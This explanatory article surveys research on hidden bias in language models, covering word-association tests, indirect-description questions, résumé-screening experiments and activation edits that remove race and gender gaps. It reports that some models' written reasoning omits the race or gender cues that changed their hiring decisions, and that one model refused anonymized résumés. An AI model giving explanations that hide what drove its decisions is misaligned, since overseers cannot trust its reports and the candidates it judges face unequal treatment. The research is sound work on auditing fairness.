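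A medical study, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), found an average score of 0.38 on a similar test. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and the small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22, which the study interprets as a sign that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes. But a low score doesn't always indicate fairness, because a model too weak to follow the task would pair words almost at random and score near 0.

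#### Indirect descriptions

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) replaced group labels in BBQ-style questions with descriptions. Llama-3.1-8B declined to guess about someone called "Muslim" or "Mohammed" but gave a stereotyped answer about a person who "prays five times a day".

Across eight downloadable models, the share of ambiguous questions correctly answered "unknown" fell from 87% with labels to 27% with descriptions. The average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31, where 1 would mean every answer was a stereotyped guess. With irrelevant descriptions, such as owning a blue pen, every model was right at least 93% of the time, so the change in format alone can't explain the errors.

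Three commercial models did better. With descriptions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a bias score of 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini guessed far more often, and its share of correct answers fell from 89% to 42%, but its guesses didn't become more stereotypical. So disparities outside the tested setting are common in these experiments but not inevitable.

### What a model encodes and what it does

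A model converts each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers called activations. A program can often tell from these activations whether the text concerns a man or a woman. This is expected, because the model needs that information to choose the right pronoun.

A simplified hiring model shows why encoding a group doesn't imply treating it differently. Let *v* be a candidate's activations, and let the model's hiring score be *w* · *v*, where *w* contains the weight given to each number. Suppose that two otherwise identical candidates from different groups differ by an amount *δ* along a direction *u*. The gap in their scores is then

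$$w\cdot(v+\delta u)-w\cdot v=\delta\,(w\cdot u).$$

If *w* · *u* is zero, the gap is zero however large *δ* is. In that case, the model encodes the group but doesn't use it in the decision. Researchers therefore have to change the encoding and check whether the outputs change.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 in *Aligned but Blind*. After post-training, the 70-billion-parameter version agreed with 8% of openly stated stereotypes about "black" and "white", down from 50%. Yet in word association tasks, it linked "black" with negative words, guilt and weapons 91% of the time, up from 64%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the activations for these two words resembled those for colours more than those for races after post-training. When the researchers strengthened the encoding of race by inserting activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, the share of biased answers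 fell from 97% to 71%.

The same experiment casts doubt on what the word test measures. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Much of the 91% may therefore reflect associations with the colour black. In Bai and colleagues' tests, too, the word "black" produced the largest racial scores and names produced smaller ones.

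Bai and colleagues also compared GPT-4's word scores with associations in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The two measures correlated at only 0.36, and the word scores predicted GPT-4's decisions better. But the embeddings came from separate OpenAI models, because GPT-4's own were not available, so this is only indirect evidence about what GPT-4 encodes.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

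*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) combined a change of setting with an edit inside the model. Models screened real résumés from information technology workers, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

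In a simple version of the task, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. With a description of Meta's culture added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

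Small changes to the prompt could make the gaps disappear or return. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the gap in the Meta test, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the disparity either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers examined its reasoning for 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either.

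This is strong evidence that an instruction can work in one setting and fail in another, but weaker evidence that the instruction had been hiding a preference. The main results all come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so the added details might have exposed an existing preference or combined with the instruction to create one.

#### Editing the directions for race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four downloadable models:

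1. They ran the model on artificial examples that differed in race or gender and averaged its activations for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gave a direction *u* for race and another for gender.
3. They calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along each direction.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint.

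For one direction, the edit is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

If the average position along the race direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, then *b* is 2, and the edit sets every activation's position to 2. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and below 1 in most. It also worked when the only signal of race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black university, although the directions came from artificial examples with more explicit signals. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

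Changing the encoding changed the decisions, which is good evidence that these models were using it. This doesn't show that the edit removed race and gender from the models, since it acts on one direction for each and the researchers weren't trying to erase the concepts. Outside researchers can't apply the edit to closed models such as GPT-4o.

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening a model's encoding of race, while Karvonen and Marks did so by neutralising it. This may be because the tasks differed. In the word test, the model first had to recognise that "black" could refer to people, whereas the résumés already contained a signal of race that could influence the decision. A weaker encoding therefore does not reliably indicate a fairer model.

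These hiring tests measure disparities between the people being judged. The user is the recruiter, so the results don't show that an assistant would give Black and white users different answers.

#### A Japanese test

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Women's names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Instructing the models to ignore names and gender did not meaningfully reduce this effect overall. The standardised effect fell by about a quarter for GPT-4o and rose slightly for Llama 3.3.

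Removing the names eliminated nearly the whole effect, but GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a clash with GPT-4o's content safety filter. Removing names would also leave other signals in place, such as the university affiliations in Karvonen and Marks's test.

### Whether only outputs matter

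One can argue that searching for hidden bias is unnecessary, because users see a model's outputs rather than its activations, and an association that never affects an answer harms nobody. Some knowledge of groups is also useful. Bai and colleagues warn that a "race-blind" model might be unable to recognise stereotypes, which an assistant needs to do when a user asks whether a job advertisement is offensive.

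Some safeguards also narrow gaps in what users receive. Post-training cut OpenAI's name-based stereotype scores to about a fifth of their previous level on selected tasks. In tests by Vedula and colleagues, a fairness instruction reduced the downloadable models' average bias score by 59%, and the same instruction with five worked examples reduced it by 79%. With the examples, the score for caste was still 0.23, compared with 0.04 or less for gender, region, religion and social class.

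Changing the model itself isn't necessarily more thorough either. Training on human feedback had no clear effect on dialect prejudice in GPT-3.5. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier edit to two small models that roughly halved racial bias but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gaps for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

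The argument from outputs is sound against anyone who infers unfair treatment from encoding alone. It doesn't count against the evidence from dialect, indirect descriptions and realistic hiring prompts, because those disparities are in the outputs. Even an auditor who cares only about outputs has to test settings beyond the one where the guardrail works. The underlying disparity also matters when the guardrail may be absent, such as when another company builds a product on the same model without it.

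A disparity that is small on average can be large for some users. If a safeguard works only in standard English, people who always write in another dialect still face the full disparity.
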